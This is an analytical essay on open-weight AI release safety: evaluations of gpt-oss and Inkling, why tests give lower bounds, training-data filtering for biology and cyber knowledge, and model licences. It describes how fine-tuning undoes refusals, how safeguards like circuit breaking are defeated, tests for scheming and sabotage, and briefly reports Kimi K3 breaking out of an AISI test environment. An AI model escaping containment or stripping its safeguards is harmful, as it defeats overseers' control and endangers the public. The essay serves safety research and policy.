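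They then compared the altered model with closed and open-weight ones. It did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below "High" in both areas. High is the level at which OpenAI's safety framework calls for stronger safeguards. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could do in biology, but it didn't substantially advance the state of the art. OpenAI said these results contributed to its decision to publish gpt-oss.

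The comparison with open models was stricter on gpt-oss than it had to be. According to OpenAI's model card, at least one existing open model came close to the maliciously trained gpt-oss on most of the biology tests without such training. If OpenAI had trained the competitors for harm as well, they would probably have scored higher, and gpt-oss would have seemed to add even less.

Before publishing, OpenAI asked two organisations, METR and SecureBio, and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its method. According to the model card, they read a draft, received unpublished details of the training data and had a one-hour question session with the researchers. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers marked as most urgent. For example, it added a test of whether the model could troubleshoot laboratory procedures.

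*Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, nevertheless describes the release decision as made without external oversight. That is too harsh if it means nobody outside OpenAI examined the evidence. But the reviewers could only advise, and OpenAI was free to ignore half of what they suggested and publish anyway. The article also criticizes the comparison with existing models because that baseline keeps shifting. It reports that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks without presenting comparable tests, so OpenAI's example didn't immediately become a norm.

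Hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the safeguards removed have since appeared, so OpenAI was right to assume people would alter the model. The existence of these versions doesn't show whether any of them caused serious harm.

### The assessment of Inkling

Thinking Machines published the weights of Inkling on 15 July 2026. That day it also offered a preview of the smaller Inkling-Small, whose weights would follow after testing, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). The company released those weights on 30 July and the next day set out its release principles and its assessment of both models in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*.

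Under the principles, the decision depends on whether the model is safe and whether the world around it is ready. To assess safety, Thinking Machines Lab asks which harmful tasks the model can complete, how accessible it is, and what happens if someone removes its guardrails. The company tried to answer these questions with its own tests, tests by outside organisations and a fine-tuning study.

Its internal tests had three tracks. The first tested what the models knew about cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and whether they could apply that knowledge in realistic settings. The second covered a wide range of misuse, through direct requests and in tasks where the model operates software tools. The third paired harmful prompts with similar but harmless ones in 17 languages, using text, images and audio. A model can refuse a written request but comply when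 the same request is spoken, so a developer has to test each type of input its model accepts. On every track, Inkling and Inkling-Small performed in line with other open-weight models.

Four outside organisations received early access to Inkling:

- Scale AI looked for general misuse that would violate the company's rules for the model's behaviour.
- Handshake AI tested how the model treats vulnerable users, including on suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and child safety.
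- FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
- Apollo Research looked for behaviour that could lead to loss of control, such as scheming, sabotage and recognising when it was being tested.

According to Inkling's developer, Scale AI, Handshake AI and FAR.AI found no capability that raised the risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. Scale AI's and Handshake AI's tests are most relevant to the many people who will use Inkling as published, while FAR.AI's are most relevant to the risk that someone will alter it to attack others.

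The fine-tuning study was meant to find the most harm Inkling could do. In its model card for the published weights, Thinking Machines says it also used versions with their refusals suppressed to estimate what Inkling could do in weapons and cyber tasks without its safeguards. Suppressing refusals reveals skills a model already has, while further training can add new ones, so a developer would ideally do both.

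Thinking Machines concluded from all of this that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models already pose. This judgement of marginal risk was fairly careful. The company says that being less dangerous than the most dangerous models is important but not sufficient, so it also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, suitability for customisation or accessibility would make harmful abilities easier to use.

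Accessibility is the hardest of these points to dismiss. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026) says that the smaller model performs comparably to Inkling at about a quarter of the size, with 276 billion parameters instead of 975 billion. This makes it attractive to both universities and attackers with modest budgets.

The company also acknowledges in the model card that Inkling still sometimes complies with harmful requests when people disguise them as role-play or phrase them indirectly. It considers this typical of open-weight models and advises businesses to add their own filters. Responsible businesses may well do so, but the advice won't stop anyone who wants the harmful answer.

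### What has changed since gpt-oss

Thinking Machines tested for more kinds of harm than OpenAI did in its study, and it had outsiders test the model as well as comment on the method. OpenAI had run many other tests on gpt-oss, so the difference is partly due to what each company chose to put in one document.

A bigger change is that the models used for comparison are now more capable. In 2025 it was reassuring that the altered gpt-oss did worse than o3, because OpenAI had judged that o3 itself was not dangerous enough to need its stronger safeguards. A developer can't argue this way in late 2026. According to Thinking Machines' own essay, Anthropic reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model, had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser and had written working attacks on them without human guidance. A model could be much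 less capable than Claude Mythos Preview and still do a great deal of damage.

Inkling's open-weight competitors are also far more capable than those of gpt-oss were, so it's less reassuring that the model adds little to them.

### Whether defenders are ready

The same test results can mean different risks depending on whether a model is released before or after hospitals and software companies fix the flaws it can exploit. Thinking Machines therefore asks whether what it calls the ecosystem, meaning layers of defence, is ready. Organisations need to repair their systems early or catch attacks in progress, and researchers need to develop tools that let AI models strengthen defences on a large scale.

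Defenders need access to capable models to prepare for them, but wider access also gives more people the chance to misuse them. The company proposes to manage this risk by releasing models in stages. It might offer monitored access through its servers, let customers fine-tune a model there without receiving the weights, or give vetted defenders access. It says the stages have to move quickly because practice with an obsolete model is of little use.

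The principles describe kinds of preparation but don't define what level would count as ready. For cybersecurity, a developer could at least measure what share of organisations had repaired the flaws its model found, and how long they took. It's much harder to say when the world is ready for a model that helps with biology. The question of readiness also made little practical difference to Inkling, because once the company had decided that the model added no material risk, it had little reason to withhold it over the state of the world's defences.

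The company's next model, Inkling 2 Small, was a harder case because it is close to the best open-weight models at programming. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) reports that it scored 25.4% on the FrontierCode benchmark, compared with 17.3% for Kimi K3 and 28.5% for a recent DeepSeek model. Skill at programming is related to skill at cyberattacks, though not the same, so a developer can't assume that such a model is behind existing ones in dangerous areas.

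Thinking Machines released the model on 5 November through Tinker, its hosted fine-tuning service, and kept the weights closed. It intended to publish them the following week, after outside testers had finished. This order follows the company's principles. However, by announcing a date before the results were in, the company showed that it expected to pass, and a week gives testers and defenders little time to act on an unexpected result. A company can still postpone a release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

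### Why a test gives only a lower bound

If testers get a model to carry out an attack, they have shown that it can, but if they fail, better methods or more time might still have worked. Their best result is therefore a lower bound on what a determined user could achieve on the same tasks with the same weights, and the errors in such tests are mostly underestimates. The result isn't a lower bound on real harm, because a practice network may be easier to break into than a guarded one, and someone who gets good answers about a pathogen may still lack a laboratory.

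One problem is that testers may make fewer attempts than an attacker would. Suppose a model completes a simulated attack 2% of the time and each attempt is independent. A tester who tries the attack 50 times has about a 36% chance of never seeing it succeed. Someone with a downloaded copy can try it 200 times, with about a 98% chance of at least one success. A company that hosts the model might notice 200 attempts at the same attack and close the account, but it cannot see attempts made on a private computer.

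The lower bound also rises with time, because people can write better software for letting the model use tools and can train it on the output of newer models. Thinking Machines used data generated by other open models, including Kimi K2.5, in the final phase of Inkling's training, according to Axios. Anyone who has Inkling's weights can similarly train it on the output of a model from 2027, which no test in July 2026 could have included.

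The usual remedy is a margin of safety. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) recommend that developers of open-weight models begin closer evaluation at a lower level of capability than closed developers do. They argue that a closed developer's safeguards and restrictions reduce the risk, so the same capability is more likely to lead to harm in a published model. The recommendation is sensible, and Z.ai's support for it is notable because Z.ai is a leading open developer. It is still unclear how large the margin should be, because nobody has a good record of how much people have improved published models beyond what their developers found.

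A developer could start to build such a record by estimating how quickly its safeguards degrade as an attacker spends more time, data and computing power. Thinking Machines lists this among the questions it wants outside researchers to study. If a model's biology score had stopped rising long before the testers ran out of money, the lower bound would probably be close to the model's true capability. A score that was still rising when they stopped would mainly reflect their budget.

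Developers also choose which models to compare theirs with, and can choose differently for each risk. Thinking Machines compared Inkling with open-weight models in its overall conclusion, but in the model card it compared Inkling's potential for loss of control with that of public frontier models. It found Inkling well below them, which is easier to achieve than being below the best open-weight model. This choice may be justified, since Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of the risks that publishing weights makes worse, for lack of substantial evidence, though they keep red lines for it. But a reader who sees only "no added risk" in a summary can't tell that the comparison was different for this risk.

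It would be fairer for developers to name the comparison models and tests in advance, and to report the result against the strongest open-weight model separately from the average. A developer whose model is typical of five others overall can truthfully call it "in line" with them even if it beats all five at one dangerous task.

### What outside testers can check

Outside testers can find abilities that the developer's staff missed, and they bring expertise and private test questions that few developers have. If their contract allows it, they can also say publicly whether the developer has described their findings fairly. They can't certify that a model is safe to publish, because their tests, like the developer's, give only a lower bound on what the model can do.

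How much testers learn depends on their access. Someone who can only send requests to a hosted model can't see what further training would do to it. Hosted fine-tuning lets testers train the model for harmful tasks on the developer's machines and measure the result, without the risk of leaks from sharing the weights. The reviewers of gpt-oss saw unpublished details of OpenAI's method, which let them judge whether it was sound, but reading a draft and asking questions for an hour can't replace repeating the experiment.

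Testers with early access also need to know that the model they tested is the one the public will get. Developers often continue training until shortly before a launch. Thinking Machines notes, for instance, that its scores on forecasting benchmarks came from a different version of Inkling than the one it released. For safety tests, an open developer could easily resolve this by having testers compute a digital fingerprint of the file they examined, which anyone could then compare with the fingerprint of the published weights. A closed developer's customers can't make this comparison because they don't have the weights.

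Publishing a model also lets any laboratory repeat the tests, including laboratories the developer never invited. This is an advantage over closed models, and it should discourage developers from exaggerating. But after publication it's too late to withhold the model, and before release the developer picks the testers and decides what to do with their findings.

### What small developers can afford

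OpenAI could imitate a capable attacker because it already had the computers, the training software and the staff. A university group or a young company usually has none of these to spare, and it can't easily hire specialists in pathogens. A team that spends little on bringing out a model's dangerous abilities will also find fewer of them, so its model will look safer than one a richer developer tested thoroughly.

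Asking every small developer for a study like OpenAI's would be unreasonable. Most of their models are far less capable than the best open-weight ones, and an ordinary evaluation with free, shared tests is probably enough for these weaker models. Researchers have published software that measures the gap between what a model will do with its refusals and what it can do without them, which removes part of the cost. Thinking Machines offers research grants of up to $50,000 in credits for subjects that include worst-case testing. A grant might pay for a useful experiment, though a company with a commercial interest in open weights isn't the ideal funder of research into their dangers.

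Small developers whose models are among the most capable in some dangerous area need more than this. They could share the cost of a testing service in which the same biologists and security specialists work for many developers. This would also make the results comparable, because the same people would try equally hard to misuse each model. Until such a service exists, a developer that can't afford this testing could offer hosted access first and leave the weights unpublished.

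The largest group of small developers is people who fine-tune someone else's model and upload the result. They may weaken its safeguards without meaning to. Casper and colleagues cite research in which even harmless fine-tuning brought out harmful behaviour. Few of these people could run a worst-case study, and the original developer can't test variants that don't exist yet. But before release, it can fine-tune its own model on a few ordinary tasks, such as customer service or medical advice, and report how much of the safety training survives.

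## Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

Fine-tuning easily undoes a model's refusals because the model still has the knowledge it was trained to withhold. A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, in which it learns from an enormous collection of text. Developers later teach it to decline certain requests, which takes far less training. This changes how the model responds but removes little of what it has learned.

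If a model never learned how to make a virus more infectious, an attacker has to teach it, which takes suitable material, computing power and some skill. Leaving out such knowledge appeals to open developers because it will be missing from every copy of the weights, including those they will never see. The usual method is data filtering, or removing text on a dangerous subject before the model trains on it. Trying to remove the knowledge after training works badly, according to Casper and colleagues.

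### Filtering biology out of a small model

EleutherAI and AISI ran one of the most thorough public tests of data filtering, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025). They trained several versions of the same 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on filtered text. Each was about a four-hundredth of the size of Kimi K3.

They first had to define which knowledge to remove. They chose knowledge that is closely related to biological weapons but harmless in itself, such as how researchers modify viruses. A public multiple-choice test called WMDP-Bio covers this kind of knowledge. The definition has to be broad enough to catch the pieces useful for making a weapon without also removing ordinary medicine from the data.

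To flag documents, they had a language model extract key terms, such as "pathogen", from 24,453 scientific texts on the subject. A simple program then searched all the training data for these terms. More than nine in ten documents contained too few of them to need further review. The rest could go to a second stage, in which a small model trained on about 198,000 examples judged whether a document was really about the subject, since a news story about food poisoning, for example, might use several of the terms without teaching anything dangerous.

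The researchers compared two filters. The stronger one skipped the second stage and removed every document the keyword search had flagged, which was 8.42% of documents in pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final phase that uses more specialised and instructive text. The weaker filter was the same in pretraining but used both stages in the final phase. It removed 4.96% of the documents in that phase, because the second stage cleared about 47% of those flagged.

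Every model then trained on 550 billion tokens, the short pieces into which a program splits text. The models trained on filtered data went through some text twice to reach that total. Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 chips and added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. However, a developer has to filter the data before training, and Casper and colleagues point out that a failure may become apparent only at the end of a long training run, when the developer might have to start again.

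Finally, the researchers tested the filtered models for both general ability and dangerous knowledge. On standard tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading, they saw no loss of ability outside biology. They had to fix WMDP-Bio, the test of dangerous knowledge, because someone who always picked the longest answer would score 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side, and on this version the filtered models did no better than chance.

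### Putting the knowledge back

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the excluded subject by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of text about it, over some 10,000 training steps. The models were substantially resistant, and withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining.

Fine-tuning on harmless text from Wikipedia didn't restore the knowledge either, so people who adapt a model for ordinary work are less likely to undo this safeguard by accident.

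The safeguards they used for comparison come from a separate line of research, which tries to make a finished model resist later training. In one method, circuit breaking, the developer trains the model to keep its usual internal activity on harmless examples, but to produce activity unrelated to its usual activity on harmful ones. This is meant to scramble the model's processing of the dangerous subject. In a second method, latent adversarial training, the developer disturbs the model's internal activity to provoke bad behaviour, then trains the model to behave well anyway.

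O'Brien and colleagues report that people can consistently undo the existing methods within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, and often far fewer. Circuit breaking, one of these methods, quickly stopped working even when they fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia. They left out another well-known method, TAR, because it is expensive and delicate, and because earlier studies had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent.

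Circuit breaking helped where filtering failed. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a closed Anthropic model, write 1,000 questions about biological threats from the summaries of 1,000 biology papers. They asked for questions that a layperson would find hard alone but trivial with the paper's summary. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included that summary. A model can use a fact in its prompt even if it never learned that fact in training, and many people now connect models to search tools that add such information to the prompt. Models with circuit breaking were much worse at using the summaries, so a developer has some reason to apply both safeguards. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the summary, which anyone with the weights can do.

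O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search tool can find the dangerous information, a person could find it without the model, so the model adds little. This argument is convincing when the information is a fact that appears in a single summary, but less convincing when a more capable model can read fifty papers, identify which methods fit together and explain why an experiment failed.

The researchers also tried teaching the models false biology because they expected false information to be harder to correct than missing information. This didn't work, and it often raised the models' scores on the dangerous subject. The researchers suspect that the false documents still exposed the models to enough biology to improve their guesses on the tests.

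There are several reasons to be careful about applying these results to the models people actually use:

- The attack was small. Each run took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost roughly $100 to rent. Retraining a model the size of Kimi K3 would cost far more, but a government or a criminal group could also spend far more.
- Larger models may learn from less. If a filter catches 99% of a million dangerous documents, 10,000 remain. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which need fewer examples to learn something, require more thorough filtering.
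- One attempt on a larger model failed. Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, which found one form of filtering ineffective. They think the details of the method may explain the difference, but developers disclose too little for a proper comparison.
- Some subjects are harder to filter than others. Filtering seems to work best when a developer removes a whole field of science or engineering. It does not seem to give lasting protection for narrow scientific topics, or for tendencies such as using toxic language, which a model can pick up from almost anywhere.

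### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Most customers would hardly notice if a model knew nothing about modifying biological viruses. Hacking knowledge is harder to separate from the programming ability they want, because finding a flaw in a program takes much the same knowledge as writing or repairing it. Moonshot tried to separate the two in Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced on 24 October 2026.

Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the model's training text and reinforcement-learning environments but kept general programming content, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). These environments are practice tasks in which a program scores the model's attempts and training reinforces the successful ones. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot had found hacking material and vulnerability-research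 tasks mixed in with the rest of the data.

Moonshot then compared K3.1 Pro with a similar version trained without these precautions, using an internal benchmark in which models find and exploit software flaws in a controlled environment. K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% and the other version 90.5%. Although K3.1 Pro failed twice as often, it still succeeded about four times in five, and its success rate was only about a tenth lower than the other version's.

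How much this would hinder an attacker depends on how many steps the attack has and whether the attacker can retry them. Suppose an attack has five steps and the benchmark score is the chance of completing each one. The unfiltered version would complete all five about 61% of the time and K3.1 Pro about 35%, so a modest difference per step becomes a large one over a long attack. But if the attacker can try each step twice, K3.1 Pro's chance rises to about 83%. That figure assumes the attempts are independent, whereas a model that fails at something hard will often fail at it again. Still, people running a model on their own machines can usually retry as often as they like, unless a failed attempt alerts the target.

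K3.1 Pro lost much less of its dangerous ability than the small biology models did, probably partly because Moonshot wanted to keep the programming skills that hacking depends on. Moonshot may also have filtered too late. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the model as built on the same base as Kimi K3, with most of the differences in later training. If so, whatever K3 learned about hacking in pretraining was already in the weights, and removing material from later phases could only stop the model from learning more.

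That would fit the least reassuring result, which is that K3.1 Pro still outperformed its predecessor on the cyber benchmark. Moonshot made the new model less dangerous than it would otherwise have been, but it is still more dangerous than the one people could already download. That is consistent with the company's stated aim of not advancing the absolute frontier of cyber capability, but it gives someone who wants to attack a hospital a better tool than before.

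No outsider had verified the figures when Moonshot announced them. The company designed the benchmark, trained both versions and reported the scores itself. An outside check is feasible, since the British and American governments' testing institutes examined the previous model before its weights were due for release (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Testing K3.1 Pro after fine-tuning it on the kind of material Moonshot removed would be even more useful.

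Moonshot deserves some credit for publishing the comparison. Maier calls this part of the announcement unusually frank for a model launch. A company that reported only the 81.0% could have attributed it to careful filtering, and nobody would have known how little difference the filter had made.

### Tencent's Hy4

Tencent, the Chinese company that owns the messaging app WeChat, released its Hy4 model on 4 November. It limited the model's cybersecurity training to defensive work, such as finding and helping to fix software flaws. Sunil and Baptista report in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* that the company excluded material on building hacking tools, breaking into systems and testing systems for weaknesses.

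Tencent's security staff tested Hy4 and found no sign that it posed higher risks in helping people break into software. They also concluded that it couldn't make harmful biological experiments meaningfully easier. These findings are about the finished model. Tencent's announcement gave no score for an unfiltered version, so it doesn't show how much filtering contributed to the result. A weaker model might have passed the same tests without filtering. Tencent said it would later publish the weights and a report on its safety tests, which could include the missing comparison.

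Tencent made a different choice from Moonshot. It kept cybersecurity as a subject and removed only the offensive part, which should leave the model more useful to people who protect systems. But finding a flaw is also the first step in exploiting it. A model that can find and repair a flaw must represent in some form what is wrong with the program, and an attacker then needs only the code to exploit it. A good programming model may be able to work out much of that code without having studied examples.

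Both companies may have had the Chinese government in mind. Ding and Anderson, reporting for Bloomberg in November 2026, connect the new models to an October proposal to ban exports of AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure. Infobae dates the draft to 16 October, eight days before Moonshot's announcement. Eight days is too short to retrain such a large model, so Moonshot must have decided earlier, perhaps because it expected the rules or because of earlier incidents. Its Kimi K3 had broken out of a test environment at AISI, and in October the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries.

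### What defenders lose

Tencent excluded material on penetration testing and reverse engineering from Hy4's training, according to Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*. But defenders often need to know how attacks work. Companies hire penetration testers to break into their systems before criminals do. Investigators use reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its original code, to find out what malicious software has done to a victim's computers.

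When Hugging Face's staff investigated the July break-in, they used GLM-5.2 partly because it would read thousands of real attack commands. A model trained without such commands wouldn't refuse the job, but it might misread them, which investigators could find harder to notice than a refusal. Moonshot argues that open-weight models help more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Filtering the training data makes a model less suited to part of that work.

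Attackers can keep using older models. Moonshot's filtering does not affect copies of Kimi K3 that people have already downloaded, so for a time it mainly holds back new abilities. That may still be worthwhile if defenders can get those abilities elsewhere, for example through vetted access to a closed model. Anthropic offers its Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations for this purpose. But a hospital that chose open weights to keep its data in-house may not want to send its security details to another company.

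O'Brien and colleagues suggest a way to reduce this drawback for hosted models. Since a filtered model can use information in its prompt, the provider could connect it to a database of sensitive knowledge only when a trusted customer is using it. An open developer could try something similar by publishing the filtered weights for everyone and giving the database only to vetted security teams, who would run both on their own machines. The database could leak, but it would not be part of the public download.

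The case for filtering is stronger in biology than in cybersecurity. Relatively few people need a model that can explain how to make a virus more transmissible, and most of them work in laboratories that could apply for special access. Knowledge of cyberattacks is useful to far more people, because nearly every organisation has software to protect. But Xiaojian Li, founder of the Chinese AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Bloomberg that removing offensive cyber material offers a good balance between cost and effectiveness, though no current method eliminates the risk.

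### Whether others can restore the knowledge

Infobae reports that the South China Morning Post doubts filtering can give lasting protection, because anyone with enough equipment can modify an open model. The experiments with small models show that this can take a lot of work. But if one group does the work and uploads the altered model, others can download it, so even a safeguard that stops most attackers gives much less protection.

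Restoring hacking skills to a filtered model is probably easier than restoring dangerous biology knowledge. The internet has many published software flaws and practice challenges, and a computer can check automatically whether an attempted break-in worked, so the model can learn from thousands of trials. In biology, much of the useful knowledge concerns what goes wrong in the lab, and people rarely write it down. Someone who can assemble good training data on it may already know enough not to need the model. Filtering could therefore keep dangerous biology knowledge out of models for longer than hacking skills, especially if developers filter the data before pretraining.

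A promise to filter pretraining data is one of the few safety commitments that an open developer can keep for every copy of its model, at least until someone retrains it. Outsiders have trouble checking whether a developer has kept this promise. When *Deep Ignorance* appeared, several leading developers had said that they filtered their data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they judged the result. A useful disclosure would include the subject filtered, the share of documents removed, and the model's scores without filtering, with filtering, and after hostile fine-tuning.

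O'Brien and colleagues went further and released their data, code and models, so other researchers can repeat the work. They could do this because the knowledge they removed was only a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. A developer that filtered out truly dangerous documents couldn't safely publish both the original and the filtered data, because anyone could compare the two to find what was removed. It could publish only the filtered data, as a developer of fully open-source models would anyway, and let independent auditors examine the removed documents in private. Moonshot and Tencent could do the same without giving up anything they sell, though they might not want auditors to see where their training data came from.

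## Licences, hosting rules and withdrawal after release

Once a developer has published a model, it can't alter the copies other people have downloaded. It can still set legal terms for using the model, ask hosting platforms to remove some copies, and withdraw its own. Suppose a company publishes a model on Hugging Face. One user fine-tunes it and uploads the result, another compresses that version to run on a laptop, and a programmer builds an app around the compressed copy. The company's licence may bind all three, but the company has probably never heard of them. Hugging Face can delete the pages it hosts, but once customers have installed the app on their own computers, almost nobody except the police and the courts can affect how they use it.

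### What licences ask of users

Many open developers release their models under licences written for software. The MIT licence lets people "use, copy, modify, merge, publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell" the work if they include the copyright notice and the licence text. Apache 2.0 also requires people who share altered files to say that they changed them, and it gives users rights to the contributors' patents, which they lose if they sue claiming that the work infringes a patent. Neither licence restricts what people use a model for. OpenAI chose Apache 2.0 for gpt-oss and DeepSeek chose MIT for R1, so neither company can object under its licence when someone uses the model to write phishing emails.

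Responsible AI Licences, or RAILs, include a list of forbidden uses. An early proposal, *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020), argues that such a licence can turn a developer's ethical guidelines into enforceable terms and complement legislation. BLOOM was the first well-known language model to have one. The licence BigScience (2022) wrote for it has 13 restrictions, on subjects from harassment and harm to minors to medical advice and law enforcement. In August 2022 BigScience adapted it into OpenRAIL-M, which any developer can use. "Open" here means people may use, alter and share the model for free, including commercially. One restriction in BigScience's text forbids using the model "To impersonate or attempt to impersonate (e.g. deepfakes) others without their consent".

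Stable Diffusion's publishers adapted the same licence a few days later but left out that restriction, along with a requirement that users disclose when content is machine-generated. People later used Stable Diffusion to make large numbers of deepfakes. Many of these still breach its licence, which forbids harassing people and exploiting minors, but leaving out the first restriction removed the clearest ground for objecting to the rest.

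Meta and Google wrote their own licences for Llama and Gemma, each with an acceptable-use policy. Meta's licence also requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, and lets Meta end the licence of anyone who breaks its terms. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*, found that the Llama, Gemma and BigScience lists of prohibited uses overlap a good deal. All three forbid harassment, for example, but in different words.

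| | MIT and Apache 2.0 | OpenRAIL-M | Llama licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden uses | None | A list in the licence | A separate acceptable-use policy |
| Duty when sharing an altered version | Keep the notices; under Apache, also mark changed files | Pass on the restrictions and a copy of the licence | Pass on a copy of the licence |
| Who might enforce it | The copyright holder, over missing notices | The original licensor, and perhaps whoever shared the altered version | Meta |

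By the end of 2023, about 40,000 software and model repositories had adopted responsible AI licences, according to *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024). A 2025 study of nearly 650,000 Hugging Face models that stated a licence found that 12.1% had use restrictions of this kind and 61.5% had ordinary open-source licences. The restricted models include some very popular ones, and *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that licences with acceptable-use policies were gaining share of downloads from those that allow any use. Some developers have dropped such restrictions. DeepSeek attached them to its V3 model in December 2024, then published R1 without any a month later.

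### Why use restrictions conflict with open source

The Open Source Initiative requires that people be able to use a work for any purpose, partly for practical reasons. Programmers routinely combine hundreds of components written by strangers. If each component had its own list of forbidden uses, a programmer would have to read every list, interpret vague words such as "harm", and check that the finished program broke none of the restrictions.

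People also disagree about who should decide which uses are wrong. BigScience's ban on medical advice probably made sense for a model as unreliable as BLOOM. But a developer who adopts OpenRAIL-M today would forbid a clinic from using its model to explain blood tests to patients, even if doctors had found that it did this well. Supporters of the open-source rule would leave such decisions to legislators and medical regulators, who can change their minds, while the terms on a published model usually stay the same.

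Some governments favour use restrictions. McDuff and colleagues cite PEReN, a French government centre for digital regulation, which prefers very open models whose licence doesn't allow unethical uses. Restrictions can help where the law has a gap, as it did in many countries for deepfakes. They add much less when they forbid what is already illegal. Someone planning a fraud risks prison anyway and is unlikely to worry about breaching the OpenRAIL-M clause against breaking the law.

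### Whether the restrictions reach altered copies

OpenRAIL-M is supposed to bind each new user through the person who supplied the model. Anyone who shares the model or an altered version must put the restrictions into their own licence "as an enforceable provision", give recipients a copy of the original licence, and require their users to comply. The licence defines altered versions broadly, including new models trained on the original's output. In the example above, the fine-tuner would have to bind the person who compresses the model, that person would have to bind the programmer, and the programmer would have to bind the app's customers. If the fine-tuner uploads the new version under the MIT licence by mistake, everyone after that may honestly believe there are no restrictions.

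*Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023), a critique of the licence's wording, points out that people who pass the model on must make the restrictions enforceable but don't have to enforce them. The licence also doesn't make clear who could enforce them. BigCode tightened the terms for its own models. Under its licence, people have rights to the model only if they obey the restrictions, and they can share altered versions under another licence only if that licence includes the same or similar restrictions.

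Licence labels on Hugging Face give some idea of how often people pass restrictions on. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) examined about 320,000 cases in which one model was derived from another and found that the licence changed in 15% of them, though many of the original models had permissive licences with no restrictions to lose. When a licence did change, the new one was usually looser. Versions of Gemma most often moved to Apache or MIT terms, although Google's licence required people to include Google's agreement with any altered copy they passed on.

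Licence restrictions are lost much more often when programmers build apps. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced popular models into about 136,000 projects on GitHub and checked that the code used them. Only 0.4% of projects using a model with an AI-specific licence kept that kind of licence. The model's licence conflicted with the project's in 35.5% of the links between them, nearly always because the programmer had chosen a permissive licence for a project built on a restricted model.

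The 35.5% depends on how one defines a conflict. Under two compatibility tables designed for ordinary software, 1.1% and 3.2% of such links conflict, largely because the tables lack rules for AI licences. The higher figure probably overstates how often programmers break a legal duty. Many apps download their model from Hugging Face when they first run instead of including it, so the customer receives it from its original page, with its original licence. It is legally debatable whether the programmer must also pass on the licence's restrictions, which the customer is unlikely to read either way.

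Laufer and colleagues suggest that the pull towards openness outweighs developers' fear of legal trouble, but carelessness may explain as much. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) checked 462 models and datasets that major organisations had released under permissive licences. Only 7 included both the licence text and a copyright notice, which are nearly all that such licences require. None of Google's 116 or Meta's 133 did. Since even companies with large legal departments omit the text of licences they chose themselves, a hobbyist who puts the wrong licence label on a Gemma variant is probably being careless rather than defying Google.

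Safety information gets lost in the same way. Laufer and colleagues found that the cards for derived models are on average about half as long as those for the original models, and that software generated about 30% of them. The programmer in the example may therefore never see the original developer's warnings about what the model does badly.

### Who enforces a licence

A developer can enforce a restriction only if it finds out that someone has broken it. McDuff and colleagues call the tools for detecting violations "severely lacking". Existing software can scan public code to find which model a program uses, but it can't detect whether the program's owner is using it to harass people. Researchers are working on hidden marks in a model or its output that might help to trace it. A small laboratory would still struggle to investigate thousands of users it doesn't know.

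Press reports sometimes reveal breaches. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an early Llama model for military use, which Meta's policy forbade. Meta called the use unauthorised, but it had no practical way to stop it because the licence did not control who had the model. Days later the company announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama.

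Meta has also done little visible to enforce its ban on removing safety measures, though breaches of this rule are much easier to find. The ban covers Llama 3.2 and later models. Llama and Alibaba's Qwen are the two most common bases for models altered to remove their refusals. Some of the altered Llama models derive from earlier versions, which Meta released without this rule. Most of the altered Llama models are on public pages with descriptive names, and Meta could ask Hugging Face to take down those that break its terms.

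Enforcing a licence in court would also be hard. Lawyers disagree about whether copyright protects model weights, since a computer produces them. Without copyright, a developer would have to rely on contract law, and someone who got the model from another user may never have agreed to a contract. BLOOM's licence would be even harder to enforce because it names the licensor as "the participants of BigScience", more than a thousand people without a legal organisation. It also reserves the right to restrict the model remotely, which nobody can do to a file on a disconnected computer. No developer of an open-weight model seems to have sued anyone over a forbidden use.

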